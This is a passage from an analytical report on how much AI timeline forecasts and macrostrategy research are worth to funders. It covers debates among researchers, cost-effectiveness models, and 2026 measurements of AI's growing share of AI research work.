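Timelines have uses besides setting spending schedules, but people disagree about how valuable those uses are. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Brundage (2022), who was then working on policy at OpenAI, accepted that timelines matter but thought that most of the benefit of studying them had already arrived. (A reposted copy of the essay carries a note withdrawing it, but the original does not.) His argument was about what this report calls persuasion value. He argued that surveys and reports had already persuaded many people that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that slightly better reports were unlikely to persuade the rest.

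Brundage argued that most useful actions are the same for any reasonable timeline. Better risk assessment, serious regulation and competent people in government are all worth pursuing as quickly as possible whether AGI is ten years away or thirty. He also said that he and his colleagues had been confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. Knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare much, because many of the risks only became clear once they could examine particular systems.

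The researcher Carl Shulman replied that some interventions are so expensive that their size depends directly on the forecast. If a project is valuable only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the project's value. He mentioned AI laboratories, chip production and US political spending, which could absorb billions of dollars a year. Brundage agreed that he would include this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

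John Wentworth was more skeptical, arguing in a discussion of *AGI timelines are mostly not strategically relevant to alignment* that timelines matter to plans such as buying up chip companies only when they are shorter than about five years. The objection was fairly strong in 2022, since a dispute between 30 years and 100 would not affect such plans. It is weaker now because Greenblatt's median is just under five years away, so people who disagree about timelines today often disagree about the range that Wentworth thought would matter.

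Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, made a different sceptical argument. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI models, and says the danger has been clearly too high and too close for at least two years. She thinks people should find a sturdier project if small changes in a forecast keep changing what they do. She has seen people abandon work that might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. Their mistake was to treat the median date as a deadline. A project that peaks in 2029 also does some good in 2027 and 2028, and AGI may well come after the median.

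This criticism is compatible with Cook's results, which also imply that small updates deserve little attention, but it doesn't show that the same is true of large ones. Several people who agreed with Elmore about the volume of discussion still thought some differences in timelines mattered. Neel Nanda, for instance, thought the difference between 2, 5, 20 and many more years was relevant to decisions, but that finer distinctions often weren't.

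A reply from tlevin, who later wrote the 2026 proposal quoted above, listed decisions that narrower timelines would change:

- **Political strategy.** Campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI.
- **Public communication.** Speeches and articles from 2025 are worth more if the eventual decision-makers will still remember them.
- **Careers.** Graduate school takes people out of action for years, which is costly if the key decisions come soon.
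- **Philanthropy.** Reasons for saving money lose much of their force if those decisions are only a few years away.
- **Technical research.** Work on today's models is worth more if the most transformative models resemble them.

Most of these name a decision, so they would pass the first item of the checklist for commissioning a study, but they don't yet include thresholds. Another commenter came closer to giving one with the example of people who specialise in influencing one US political party. Someone who expects transformative AI by January 2029 has a reason to specialise in Republicans, who hold the presidency until then, while on longer timelines Democrats have an even chance of holding it. Specialists can't easily split their effort between parties, so a modest change in credence could matter much more for their choice than for a spending schedule.

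Even Elmore's project may depend on timelines more than she says. David Kristoffersson cited Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore answered that trying to time the campaign is too clever, and that a pause gains support the longer people have to think about it. She can ignore most timeline forecasts if political influence grows with use, but if campaigners can use it up, they need to know when to use it, just as Cook's funder needs to know when to spend money. Timelines research is therefore useful to a pause campaign only if influence can run out, and research on how campaigns gain and lose influence might settle whether it can.

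Some funders evidently thought their own decisions depended on timelines, since they offered prizes for arguments that would change them.

### Weighting timelines by leverage

To divide a budget across AI timelines, a funder needs to know both how likely each timeline is and how much good a dollar would do on it, since a dollar may do more good on one than on another. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of an action given a particular timeline. People often say that short timelines have more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. A comment on *Broad timelines* adds that short timelines are easier to plan for because the world will have changed less.

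Forethought finds this argument incomplete. Preventing a takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one, and the second factor also varies with timelines. If fully automated AI research comes by the end of 2027, a small group is more likely to seize extreme power. If it comes in 2045, China is more likely to be in front, which Forethought thinks would make the future worse, and the world will have spent longer exposed to engineered pandemics and war. Two of its researchers estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding four kinds of failure:

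| Researcher | Automated AI research by 2027 | By 2035 | Ratio of 2035 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 1.54 |

The researchers differ by a factor of four or five about how good the future will be, but the choice between timelines depends only on the ratio. If both timelines are equally likely, someone should concentrate on 2027 if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more there than in 2035 by one estimate, or 54% more by the other. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start work at once may well meet this condition. It is less convinced about funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027 and might later be able to hire thousands of AI researchers. It therefore suggests that funders trying to prevent a takeover focus on scenarios closer to 2035. People trying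 to improve a future without takeover should look even further ahead, since such a future is more likely on long timelines.

The estimates are fragile, and Forethought says it could have ranked short timelines first if it had made them on a different day. For a funder who can divide its budget, this uncertainty may deserve more attention than the dates. In the logarithmic model, if a funder with a credence of 0.5 in early arrival learns that early spending has three times the leverage of late spending, the best share to spend early rises from 50% to 75%. Making that change is worth as much as a 14% larger budget, compared with 2% for the 10-point change in credence.

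### Forecasting decisions instead of capabilities

tlevin's proposal combines these ideas. The default forecast, on this view, should be of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and should take the form of a distribution over years instead of a single date. Some of those decisions have probably already happened, and others will come well after AI research is automated. Anyone using the forecast should then weight each period by the leverage they would have in it.

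The example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. It would make the student 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. With a deadline at the end of 2033, the student could work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 1.4 times the impact equals seven ordinary years, so the two options tie.

Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution that puts 15% of decision importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. The degree makes no difference in the last period, so this comparison omits that period. Starting work now then scores 15 + 45 = 60, and taking the degree scores slightly more, at 1.4 × 45 = 63. But tlevin also guesses that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036, which raises the score for starting now to 3 × 15 + 45 = 90 and leaves the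 degree at 63.

The value of a better forecast differs greatly between the two versions. With equal leverage, raising the estimated share of importance before 2029 from 15% to just over 18% would be enough to change what the student should do. With triple leverage, the share would have to fall below 6% before the degree was worth taking. At a 15% share, any leverage multiplier above 1.2 is enough to rule out the degree, and the evidence for a multiplier of three is thin. tlevin adapted that figure from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and says it may be totally wrong.

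Forecasts of decision importance are also harder to check than forecasts of capabilities. Forecasters can agree on a test for whether AI has automated AI research and score their predictions against it. No comparable test would show that 25% of the importance fell between 2029 and 2032, even decades later. A forecaster could partly avoid this problem by predicting particular decisions, such as whether the US will, before January 2029, require a licence to train the largest models, and letting each funder judge how much those decisions matter.

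## Estimates of the marginal value of macrostrategy and prioritisation research

A funder of macrostrategy usually has to decide whether to pay for one more project or researcher, often on a question much less well defined than AI timelines. That decision depends on marginal value, the good that the next unit of spending adds, which can be very different from the average value of the field's past work. Most available estimates are for prioritisation research, which compares causes and projects to find where money does the most good. Macrostrategy overlaps with prioritisation research, and both have much of their effect by changing what funders do.

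### A model of research that influences funders

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises foundations, built a model for comparing charitable projects across causes. Part of it estimates what research is worth if it moves a funder's money to a better use. The inputs are:

- *F*, the chance of finding a funder to work with (100% if the researchers already have one)
- *R*, the chance that the report calls for a change
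- *A*, the adoption probability
- *M*, the money the funder could move each year
- *b₀* and *b₁*, the good a dollar does before and after the change
- *T*, the years of credit, meaning how much sooner the change happens because of the research

The expected benefit is

F × R × A × M × (b₁ − b₀) × T

and dividing the project's cost by this gives the cost of each unit of good. In global health the unit is the DALY, a lost year of healthy life.

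In one global health example, two and a half staff work on a report for eight weeks, after somebody has spent the equivalent of three months finding the funder. At $181,000 per person per year, the project costs about $115,000. The report has a 90% chance of recommending a change and the funder has a 30% chance of acting on it, so the chance that funding moves is 27%. On average, about $257,000 moves from a programme that averts a DALY for $1,000 to one that does so for $100, which raises the number of DALYs averted from 257 to 2,565. After allowing for a 1% chance that the recommendation is backwards, the gain is 2,262 DALYs, at about $50 each.

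In the other example, the research costs about $88,000 and moves a similar sum from work that costs $20,000 per DALY averted to work that costs $250. This averts about 1,004 more DALYs, at roughly $89 each. GiveWell's recommended charities averted a DALY for about $50 to $100, so on these assumptions the research is about as cost-effective as some of the best charities.

The funder in the $88,000 example initially paid twenty times as much per DALY averted as the other funder, yet the research produced a smaller gain, because the gain depends more on the cost-effectiveness of the new programme than on that of the old one. If this funder had started at $1,000 per DALY instead of $20,000, the gain would have been only a quarter smaller. If the new programme had averted a DALY for $125 instead of $250, the gain would have doubled.

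The model also implies that it can be better to help an ineffective funder become mediocre than to help a good one improve slightly. Moving a dollar from work that costs $20 per DALY averted to work that costs $10 averts an extra 0.05 DALYs, while moving it from $6 to $5 averts an extra 0.033.

An overall figure like 27% can result from quite different problems. In one of Rethink Priorities' animal welfare examples, the report has only a 30% chance of recommending a change, but the funder is 99% likely to act if it does. The product is nearly the same as in the global health example. A team in the animal welfare position should look for better questions, while a team whose funder has only a 30% chance of acting on a recommended change should probably spend more time with the funder.

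Rethink Priorities lists several limitations of the model. It treats each funder as acting alone and ignores both the cost of winding down old grants and the option of investing the money for later. It suits research that estimates the cost-effectiveness of particular projects, but can't easily value work on general questions such as how much to discount the future. It also treats the chance of finding something better as independent of how good the funder's current grants are, although improvements should get harder to find as the grants improve. For the same reason, a research team that keeps advising one funder should expect its later reports to be worth less.

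### An illustrative estimate for AI safety

Suppose a group of AI safety funders spends $100 million a year, of which research could move 20%. Suppose also that the new grants would do 30% more good per dollar, and that the overall chance of a change is 27%, as in the global health example. With one year of credit, the research is worth

$100 million × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.27 ≈ $1.6 million

a year, meaning that it does as much good as an extra $1.6 million of the funders' present grants. All of these inputs are assumptions. (The 27% combines a 90% chance that the report calls for a change with a 30% adoption probability. Measured rates of adoption are a separate matter.)

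At $115,000, the project would return about 14 times its cost, and would break even if the new grants were only about 2% better than the old ones. But serious strategy research often takes much longer than eight weeks. Five researcher-years at $181,000 each would cost $905,000, and the new grants would have to be at least 17% better for the project to break even.

In a product like this, a 10% change in any input changes the answer by 10%. The input that dominates is therefore the one people know least about. The table changes one input at a time, using ranges that seem plausible but that nobody has measured:

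| Input | Starting figure | Range | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $100m | $80m to $150m | $1.3m to $2.4m |
| Share that could move | 20% | 10% to 40% | $0.8m to $3.2m |
| Chance the report calls for a change | 90% | 30% to 90% | $0.5m to $1.6m |
| Adoption probability | 30% | 10% to 60% | $0.5m to $3.2m |
| Years of credit | 1 | 0.5 to 5 | $0.8m to $8.1m |
| Gain per dollar | 30% | −30% to 300% | −$1.6m to $16.2m |

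The estimate depends most on the gain per dollar, and even this range may be too narrow. If someone believes that the best AI interventions are 100 times as effective as the median one, and that research could move the $20 million from median grants to the best ones, they would value the same report at over $500 million.

The gain is also the only input that can be negative. Rethink Priorities gives its global health recommendations a 99% chance of pointing in the right direction. If a wrong recommendation loses as much as a right one gains, that multiplies the benefit by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a reduction of only 2%. People disagree about whether many AI safety interventions help or harm, so 70% might be more realistic for AI safety. The multiplier would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the report would be worth about $650,000, falling to zero if the chance were 50%.

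### Why AI safety lacks a unit

The claim that new grants do 30% more good assumes a way to measure the good done by both the old and the new grants. Global health researchers can express the effects of bed nets and vaccines in DALYs, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent. One grant might slightly reduce the chance that an AI system escapes human control, and another might slightly reduce the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power. To compare them, a funder has to estimate how bad each outcome would be and how much each grant changes its probability.

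Rethink Priorities converted the reduction of existential risk into years of human life, but the results were very unstable. The model draws random values for its uncertain inputs and repeats the calculation 150,000 times. When it allows for a long future, the average can still be positive on one run and negative on the next. The intervention changes nothing in most of the simulated futures, but in a few it saves a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy, and in a few others it causes extinction. If an intervention mattered in only one future in a million, 86% of runs of this size would contain no such future. Rethink Priorities found that the averages stabilise only after billions of repetitions.

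More computing doesn't make the unit much more useful, because the answer depends mainly on how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they settle other star systems. Two funders could agree on how a grant affects AI risk in the next decade and still disagree enormously about its value. The part of the model that values research covers only global health and animal welfare.

### Pricing research by risk removed per dollar

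Barrett measures risk removed per dollar, which avoids some of this because it doesn't require putting a dollar value on lives or the future. He asks how much a funder could spend on research before doing the research and then acting would remove no more risk per dollar than acting immediately.

Suppose the best option today costs *c* and lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by *r*. After the research, the funder picks an option that costs *c′* and lowers it by *r′*. The most the funder should pay for the research, *w*, makes the two rates equal:

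r / c = r′ / (c′ + w), so w = c × r′ / r − c′

with averages taken over what the research might find. If today's option costs $10 million and removes 2 units of risk, and research would lead to one that costs the same and removes 3, then *w* is 10 × 3/2 − 10 = $5 million. The funder would spend $15 million in total for 3 units, which is the same $5 million per unit as before.

Barrett illustrates the method with two options. A programme to track and deflect asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, but wouldn't work on dark comets, which telescopes may not spot until they are on their way to Earth. Storing a year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, and could help people survive an asteroid, a comet or a nuclear war.

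| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Better option on average | Food | Asteroid programme |
| Chance that the other option is really better | 20% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

The choice of which risks to count reverses the recommendation, so studying each risk separately could mislead a funder who cares about all of them. Barrett says the inputs are only illustrative.

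On average, research has no value if the funder would choose the same option whatever it found, contrary to Barrett's claim that research can have value even when the best option stays the same. A study might find that the asteroid programme is cheaper or more effective than expected, which would make *w* positive, but it might equally find that the programme is worse. Before the study, nobody can expect its results to raise or lower their estimates on average, so in this case the formula reduces to *c* − *c* = 0.

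The $400 million must therefore come from the 0.1% chance that food storage is the better option, or roughly $400 billion each time the research changes the choice. To get this benefit, a funder who had planned to spend $7.5 billion on asteroids would have to spend $1.8 trillion on food storage. Barrett assumes that budgets are no obstacle, but almost no real funder could act on the finding. The $2 billion figure is easier to believe. It comes from a 20% chance of switching to the cheaper option, with an average benefit of about $10 billion per switch.

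Barrett's claim is closer to the truth if the funder can change how much it spends. As *Prioritization when size matters* points out, a funder can put much more money into an opportunity that turns out to be great. Suppose a foundation has to spend $1 million on AI safety, and one project is certain to be its best choice there. The project does either 2 or 4 units of good per dollar, with equal probability. The foundation has another $5 million in a different field, where each dollar does 3 units. If it learns that the project does 4, it can move the $5 million and gain 5 million units. The research is therefore worth 2.5 million units on average, although the best AI project never changes. (The research does still change a decision here, namely how much to spend.)

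The formula has a worse problem for AI, where it is often unclear whether an option helps or harms. Suppose a briefing programme costs $1 million and would either lower the annual probability of catastrophe by 10 in a billion or raise it by 12 in a billion. With a credence of 0.6 that it helps, the expected reduction is 1.2 in a billion. Perfect information would raise this to 6 in a billion and lower the expected cost to $0.6 million, so Barrett's formula values the information at 1 × 6/1.2 − 0.6 = $4.4 million. With a credence of 0.55, the formula gives about $54 million, because the expected reduction in the denominator falls to 0.1 in a billion. The standard EVPI rises only from 4.8 to 5.4 in a billion.

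The formula therefore suits funders who already have a reliable way to reduce risk and want to know whether another would be cheaper. It also assumes constant annual probabilities, which is hard to accept for a technology changing as quickly as AI.

### Where AI strategy is on the S-curve

These models estimate the value of one project at a time. In 2019 Rozendal and colleagues proposed a model of how the value of the next project changes as a field matures. The researchers expect the total value produced by research on values, strategy or tactics to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Marginal value is the slope of this curve, so it rises and then falls.

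Progress in strategy research is slow at first for two reasons. If people are still unsure what they want to achieve, much of the work will address the wrong questions. The questions are also tangled, so researchers have to separate them and agree on terms. Once that is done, each answer suggests several new questions and researchers waste less effort. Later, the big questions are either solved or too hard. Most of what remains is detail or depends on information that nobody has yet, so tactics research becomes more valuable than further strategy research.

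Rozendal and colleagues summarise their advice as "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". They thought this level was strategy for work on existential risk. They didn't recommend moving everyone into strategy, since a moral philosopher might make a poor strategist, and some early work on tactics could show which strategic questions matter.

It is hard to use the model without knowing where a field is on the curve. Research that seems to achieve little could be early or late. If the curve is a logistic function, a common S-shape, the next project is worth 36% of its peak value when the field has produced a tenth of its eventual value, and again when it has produced nine-tenths. Someone who wants more funding can always say that the field is early, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would count:

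| Evidence | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Vague and tangled together | Clear, with new ones appearing quickly | Small, very hard, or waiting for new facts |
| Typical project | Clarifies terms, or turns out to be irrelevant | Builds on earlier answers | Refines an accepted answer |
| Decisions changed per researcher-year | Few | Rising | Falling |

Some of the evidence suggests that AI strategy research is at an early stage. 80,000 Hours says that researchers have to take on messy, ill-defined questions, often without more experienced people to turn to. It also reports that people now work on a much wider range of AI risks than misalignment, partly because of macrostrategy research. This looks more like the middle of the curve. A commenter told Rozendal and colleagues that researchers had nearly run out of crucial considerations they could reliably find, which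 would put the field at a late stage.

These views are compatible if AI strategy is several fields. People have studied AI timelines for years, so the next general report on them may change few minds. But research on how to govern a society with millions of digital minds has barely begun. A funder would learn more by estimating the returns to further research separately for each question.

The last row of the table is the most useful evidence, but small numbers make it hard to interpret. Suppose ten researcher-years of work changed one grant, and the next ten changed four. This would be only weak evidence that the research had become more productive, because if the true rate had stayed the same, chance would split five changes at least this unevenly 38% of the time.

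The curve also leaves out how much time is left. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the sooner somebody expects a dangerous event, the stronger the case for acting on current best guesses. In 2019 they were unsure about AI timelines and reluctant to assume short ones. A funder who expects the most important decisions within five years might reasonably prefer tactics research even if strategy research is still on the steep part of its curve, because a new strategy takes time to put into practice.

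### Current staff and money

Qureshi (2026), in *Work on macrostrategy research to help shape humanity's future*, estimates that there are probably only dozens of dedicated macrostrategy researchers in the world. This doesn't show where the field is on the curve of diminishing returns, since a field can be small because it is new or because people have given up on it.

Prioritisation research has more staff, but few of them compare causes. In 2025 Rethink Priorities estimated how ten organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, divided their prioritisation work. The total came to about 222 full-time staff:

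| Type of work | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing projects within one cause | 198.1 | 89% |
| Comparing whole causes | 19.5 | 9% |
| Comparing projects across causes | 4.0 | 2% |

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford accounted for 15.8 of the 19.5 people comparing causes, and it has since closed. Unless its researchers are doing similar work elsewhere, fewer than four of those 19.5 remain.

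The shares provide little information about AI strategy, though, because choosing between ways of making AI safer counts as work within one cause. The largest category therefore includes all 32 staff attributed to the Centre for the Governance of AI, along with malaria researchers and grantmakers. The ten organisations included no specialist in AI macrostrategy, such as Forethought.

New AI strategy teams are starting small. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) puts Rethink Priorities' 2025 spending on its new AI strategy team at about $25,000, out of $5.75 million for the whole organisation. Davis and colleagues thought the team could use another $525,000 by the end of 2026. The team hadn't yet published anything when 80,000 Hours reviewed the field in 2026.

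The amount of money that prioritisation research influences is much larger. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to charities that year and raised $616 million. Less is known about the amount for AI. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) describes a network of more than 70 organisations that direct donations, but has no good estimate for some of them, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The $100 million in the illustration above could therefore be far too high or too low for any particular group of funders.

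### Who gets the credit

Research that influences how money is spent doesn't necessarily improve how it is spent. 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research*, an older profile of the field, lists a British government decision to put £2.5 billion into research on the diseases that cause the most suffering. The Global Priorities Project had argued for this, but so had others, and 80,000 Hours say the project was only a small part of the process. If it deserves 1% of the credit, it influenced £25 million, and if it deserves 0.1%, it influenced £2.5 million. Nobody can observe the true share, and the research looks ten times better at 1% than at 0.1%.

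The years of credit in Rethink Priorities' model have the same problem. Without the research, a funder might have reached the same conclusion six months later, or not for a decade. Asking the funder may not help much, because people are often wrong about what they would have done. The answer can also differ between changes at the same foundation, which might soon have made most of them anyway but never have thought of one. In AI strategy, the years of credit can't extend past the decision the research was meant to inform, and they will be fewer if AI systems can soon do the same research cheaply.

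Even organisations that ask donors what they would have given otherwise get answers that are hard to compare. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring counterfactual impact* announces a report on data from 22 organisations that raise money for effective charities. Their surveys differed so much that a gap between two estimates might reflect the questions rather than the donors. The report converts the estimates to a common method. According to Rethink Priorities, it also disputes the widespread belief that effective altruists would have donated anyway. If that belief is wrong, some organisations have been claiming too little credit.

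Researchers can avoid part of the problem by allocating the money themselves. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that pools donations and divides them among causes based on its own research, so it no longer has to persuade a foundation to act on each finding. But it still has to work out where its donors would otherwise have given, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a change in the fund's grants came from the research or from the researchers' earlier opinions.

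### What the next researcher adds

The field's record tends to produce impressive averages, but these don't measure the value of additional research. According to 80,000 Hours, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy spent about $2.5 million on global priorities research in 2015 and advised on $76.7 million of grants, or about $31 in grants for every dollar of research. The foundation behind those grants would presumably have given away much of the money anyway, and the ratio doesn't show what another $1 million of research would have changed.

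80,000 Hours' guess about marginal value is much more modest. It suggests that good prioritisation by governments and charities might lower the risk of extinction by 1% to 10%, and that doubling the field's resources would achieve about 1% of the full benefits. The field was then spending $5 million to $10 million a year. These figures imply that another $5 million to $10 million a year would lower the risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. Each extra $1 million could then lower it by 0.001% to 0.02%, a 20-fold range that comes entirely from 80,000 Hours' own guesses. That could still be excellent value if the stakes are high enough, but the range is too wide for a funder to use in deciding whether to hire a strategist or a safety engineer.

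GiveWell has come closer to measuring marginal value. In 2023, its staff looked for faults in the research behind its four top charities. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that they found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. They expected that fixing these could lead GiveWell to make between $5 million and $40 million of grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to drop a similar amount that it would have made, out of a total of about $325 million. The extra research was therefore expected to redirect between 1.5% and 12% of the money. If the new grants were 30% better than the ones they replaced, the research would be worth $1.5 million to $12 million.

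An AI safety funder could run the same exercise before paying for another strategist. It could ask someone to spend a month looking for flaws in the reasoning behind its largest grants. Staff would write down beforehand how much money they expect this to redirect, and the funder could then compare that forecast with the grants it made a year later.

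## How much later AI research lowers the value of research now

Suppose a funder pays for a year of research on how people should divide up other star systems. Nobody will have to decide this for a long time, and by then AI systems may be able to do a year's work on it in an afternoon. Even excellent research now could have no effect on the decision, because a better answer would be available before anyone had to make it.

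In 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a colleague turned this into a general argument about which strategy questions can wait. There are already more open questions than researchers have time for. At some point, AI and growing public attention will greatly increase the world's capacity for strategy research, say to a hundred times today's level. Work done now will then be a tiny part of the total, so it matters mainly if it informs a decision made before the increase, or if it makes the increase come sooner or go better. They guess that the increase will come in about five years, but that it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years.

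Even a hundredfold increase in research capacity wouldn't make earlier work worthless immediately. After the increase, researchers would do about eight years of work at today's pace in a month. Suppose they have already put five years into a question, and that returns are logarithmic, so the value of a little more work is inversely proportional to the total work done. If the decision falls a month after the increase, the total is about 13.3 years instead of 5, and a week of work today keeps 5/13.3, or 38%, of its value. If the decision falls a year after the increase, the week keeps only 5%. Later AI research therefore lowers the value of work today most for decisions that come well after the increase.

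### Questions to keep and questions to postpone

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would keep working on five kinds of question:

- how AI will develop over the next few years, and which institutions it will change or weaken
- which dangers could arrive early, such as a few people gaining too much power
- which early choices will be hard to reverse, and what position would be a good one to start the next period from
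- what people can influence now, including the order in which society automates different kinds of work
- basic concepts, such as which AI systems to think of as entities and which as tools

For issues that arise later, they reverse the usual burden of proof. They assume that a question can wait unless somebody has a specific reason to answer it now, and they don't accept "this area is important and neglected" as such a reason. Most areas contain some questions of each kind:

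| Area | Work on now | Postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| AI safety | Making AI systems reliable enough to trust with harder problems | How governments should align or deploy superintelligence |
| Coups | Near-term seizures of power | Coups that only much stronger AI would make possible |
| AI welfare | Which decisions will be hard to undo, and when they will come | Exactly how companies should respond to what models report about themselves |
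| Space | Useful concepts and a little scoping | How to divide up galaxies |

They think it is always reasonable to study when an issue will arise. They also recommend a low-effort first answer to most postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait. They keep basic concepts on the list because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise better ones, so a good concept from a human researcher could stay useful for longer. One commenter was sceptical about this item because such work is slow and especially hard to evaluate.

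### The redundancy discount

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the argument works if people know which questions will get a hundred times as much work later, but that they usually don't. Let *q* be the chance that later work will make today's redundant, and *V* the value of today's work if no such help comes. If help cuts that value to a hundredth, the work is worth

(1 − q) × V + q × V/100

At a *q* of 50% this is about half of *V*, and at 90% it is about a tenth. In the 50% case, a late question is therefore still the better choice if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as an early one. Ord thinks this won't be rare, because a person's best topic in one category is often much better than their best in another.

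The discount also affects how to divide a larger effort. With logarithmic returns, the best share for each question is proportional to its importance multiplied by 1 − *q*. Suppose 16 researchers have three equally important questions to cover, with a 0%, 50% and 90% chance of redundancy. The best division is ten researchers, five and one. A funder who used redundancy as a filter would put all 16 on the first question. (The rule applies to the total work on each question, so if other groups already have five people on the second one, the funder should add only one or two there.)

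Ord acknowledges that his calculation allows only for no help or overwhelming help. Suppose instead that later researchers are equally likely to add nothing, ten times today's work or a hundred times. With logarithmic returns, today's work keeps all of its value in the first case, 1/11 in the second and 1/101 in the third, for an average of 37%. Nearly all of that average comes from the case with no help. Applying the formula once to the average amount of later work, which is about 37 times today's, would badly understate the value that today's work keeps, putting it at less than 3%.

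### Planning for worlds without timely help

Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but objected to treating the discount as a simple reduction in value. If late-stage research matters only when AI help doesn't come in time, researchers should plan for that case explicitly. A report on dividing up space, for example, should be written for leaders who must decide quickly with little advice. Ord agreed, though he found this easier to do within a project than when choosing between projects.

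The comparison also depends on how much influence researchers would have in worlds where help doesn't come. Suppose a late question is worth eight times as much as an early one without help, and nothing with it. If the chance of help is 90%, the late question is worth 0.8 times as much as the early one, so the funder should choose the early one. But if researchers would have twice as much influence as expected when help fails to come, perhaps because so few other people have useful advice, the figure rises to 1.6 and the funder should choose the late one. If they would have half as much, it falls to 0.4. Cotton-Barratt thinks worlds without timely help look significantly worse but is unsure whether people have more influence over them. Misjudging this influence by a factor of two matters as much as the difference between a 90% and an 80% chance of help.

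People may also be able to make timely help from AI more likely. Suppose this help would raise the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 60%. Work that raises the chance of getting help from 50% to 51% then adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. Now suppose late-stage research would add 0.3 points without help and nothing with it. With a 50% chance of help, that research adds only 0.15 points on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, instead of concentrating on handing it over to AI successfully.

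Ord and Cotton-Barratt also disagree about how high *q* can reasonably go. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that a large amount of AI analysis will come before a key issue has to be settled. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is easy for issues far enough away. He suggests that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone went to the Moon. Both could be right, since Ord accepts that confidence above 90% is reasonable for some questions and only doubts that it is for many.

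### Why help could come too late

Some of Ord's doubts are about who will have access to AI help. The first AI systems that are good at strategy may exist only inside a company, where outside researchers can't use them. Even METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026, did not get unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

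Ideas also take time to spread. Suppose AI help arrives in five years and a government makes a decision in six. If legislators need two years to absorb a new idea and build support for it, the research has to be finished within four years, before the help arrives. Other preparations, such as monitoring for engineered pandemics, also take time. Early work can also affect which norms people settle on. A commenter gave this as the best reason for studying AI welfare now, since bad norms might be hard to change later.

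Doing some research now also teaches people to judge similar research by AI systems later, much as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. This matters because AI systems could produce many convincing but poor reports. The need for this skill seems to justify thoroughly researching a few of the questions that would otherwise be postponed, but not all of them, since learning to judge one strategy report should help people judge others.

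AI abilities are uneven, so AI could get better at engineering long before it gets better at philosophical or strategic judgement. For this reason, 80,000 Hours think it unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon, and prefer a portfolio in which some people keep looking ahead.

### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence on timing comes from AI research, which AI companies have measured much more closely than strategy. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development.

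*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and had Claude grade each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and did none of it with full autonomy.

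That is very fast growth, but it is far short of a hundredfold increase in capacity. If the tasks Claude led took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the same staff would get about 1.35 times as much done. This leaves out any speed-up on tasks that people still lead. For a hundredfold increase, each project would have to take 1% of the human time it takes now, or AI would have to work without people.

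METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which of these figures to prefer.

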